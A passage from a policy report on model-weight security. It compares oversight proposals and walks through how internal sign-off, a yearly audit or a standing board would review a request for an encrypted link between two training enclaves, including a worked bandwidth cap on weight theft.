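| Nevo | No, but attack exercises every three months | Yes | They could require repairs |
| ARI | Yes | Not at first | Yes |
| Sexton | Yes, if CAISI does the vetting | No | Yes, a model's release |
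| OpenAI | Yes | Partly, through outside assessors | No |

None of these proposals would create a permanent outside body that examines how a company protects its weights and can refuse permission. Congress could come fairly close by adding weight security to ARI's list and giving its examiners access to intelligence about attackers.

### One link under three kinds of review

The company that wants to train one model at two sites needs an exception to the draft SL5 standard, which bans direct connections between enclaves. The table compares three ways of handling the company's request for a link with two encryptors at each end.

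| | Internal sign-off | Yearly audit | Standing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The engineers' tests and the suppliers' claims | Written requirements, device settings, samples of logs, and interviews | The design, the encryptors' source code and parts lists, measured traffic needs, and the NSA's opinion |
| Who decides | A company executive | The same executive, after reading the auditor's report | The board, which gives written reasons |
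| If the question stays open | The link runs, and nobody has to return to it | The report may mention the doubt, and the link runs | The approval ends on a fixed date unless the board renews it |
| If a new attack appears | The security team responds, if it hears of the attack | The auditor considers it at the next visit, unless the contract requires an earlier one | The board can suspend the link and reopen the review |

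Internal sign-off might take a week, and the executive might be right. The auditor could find that one team manages the keys for both encryptors, which the executive had missed. But if the written requirements allow the link, passing the audit would not resolve the main doubt.

Suppose the board considers a fast link too dangerous for now, but sees some use in a slow one. It approves the link for 90 days, on condition that the two enclaves together send out no more than 0.1 Mbit/s over all their network connections. A thief who used the whole allowance could take

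100,000 bits per second × 86,400 seconds × 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ bits.

A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, occupies 4 × 10¹² bits. The thief would therefore have about a fifth of it when the approval ended. He would keep that portion if the board renewed the approval, and could have 39% of the model after two approval periods and 58% after three. To keep the total from passing half, the board could renew the approval only once for the same model. Researchers would still have to test how useful half a model is to a thief.

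The cap allows about 2,000 words a second but rules out training across both sites, so the company would have to train at one site and carry the finished weights to the other on drives. Meanwhile, it could test joint training on a small model whose theft would do little harm. The board should say in advance what results would justify a faster link, because otherwise the company has no reason to pay for the tests.

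Suppose that, four months after the first approval, the NSA learns that a foreign service can exploit a flaw in software that both encryptors use. Under internal sign-off, the company may not hear of the flaw unless someone there has a clearance. Nevo wants the government to speed up clearances for key industry staff, which would help here even without a board. The yearly auditor may not be due back for months and may have no clearance either.

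The board's chair could suspend the link the same day without telling the company why, and the sites would go back to using drives. Even if an intruder had been sending out weights since the first day, the cap would have limited the loss to about a quarter of the compressed model.

This assumes that the NSA tells the board about the flaw. The agency also spies on foreign networks, and might keep the flaw secret to use it there. The board would then know no more than the company, and until the approval expired, the link would stay on and only the cap would slow a thief.
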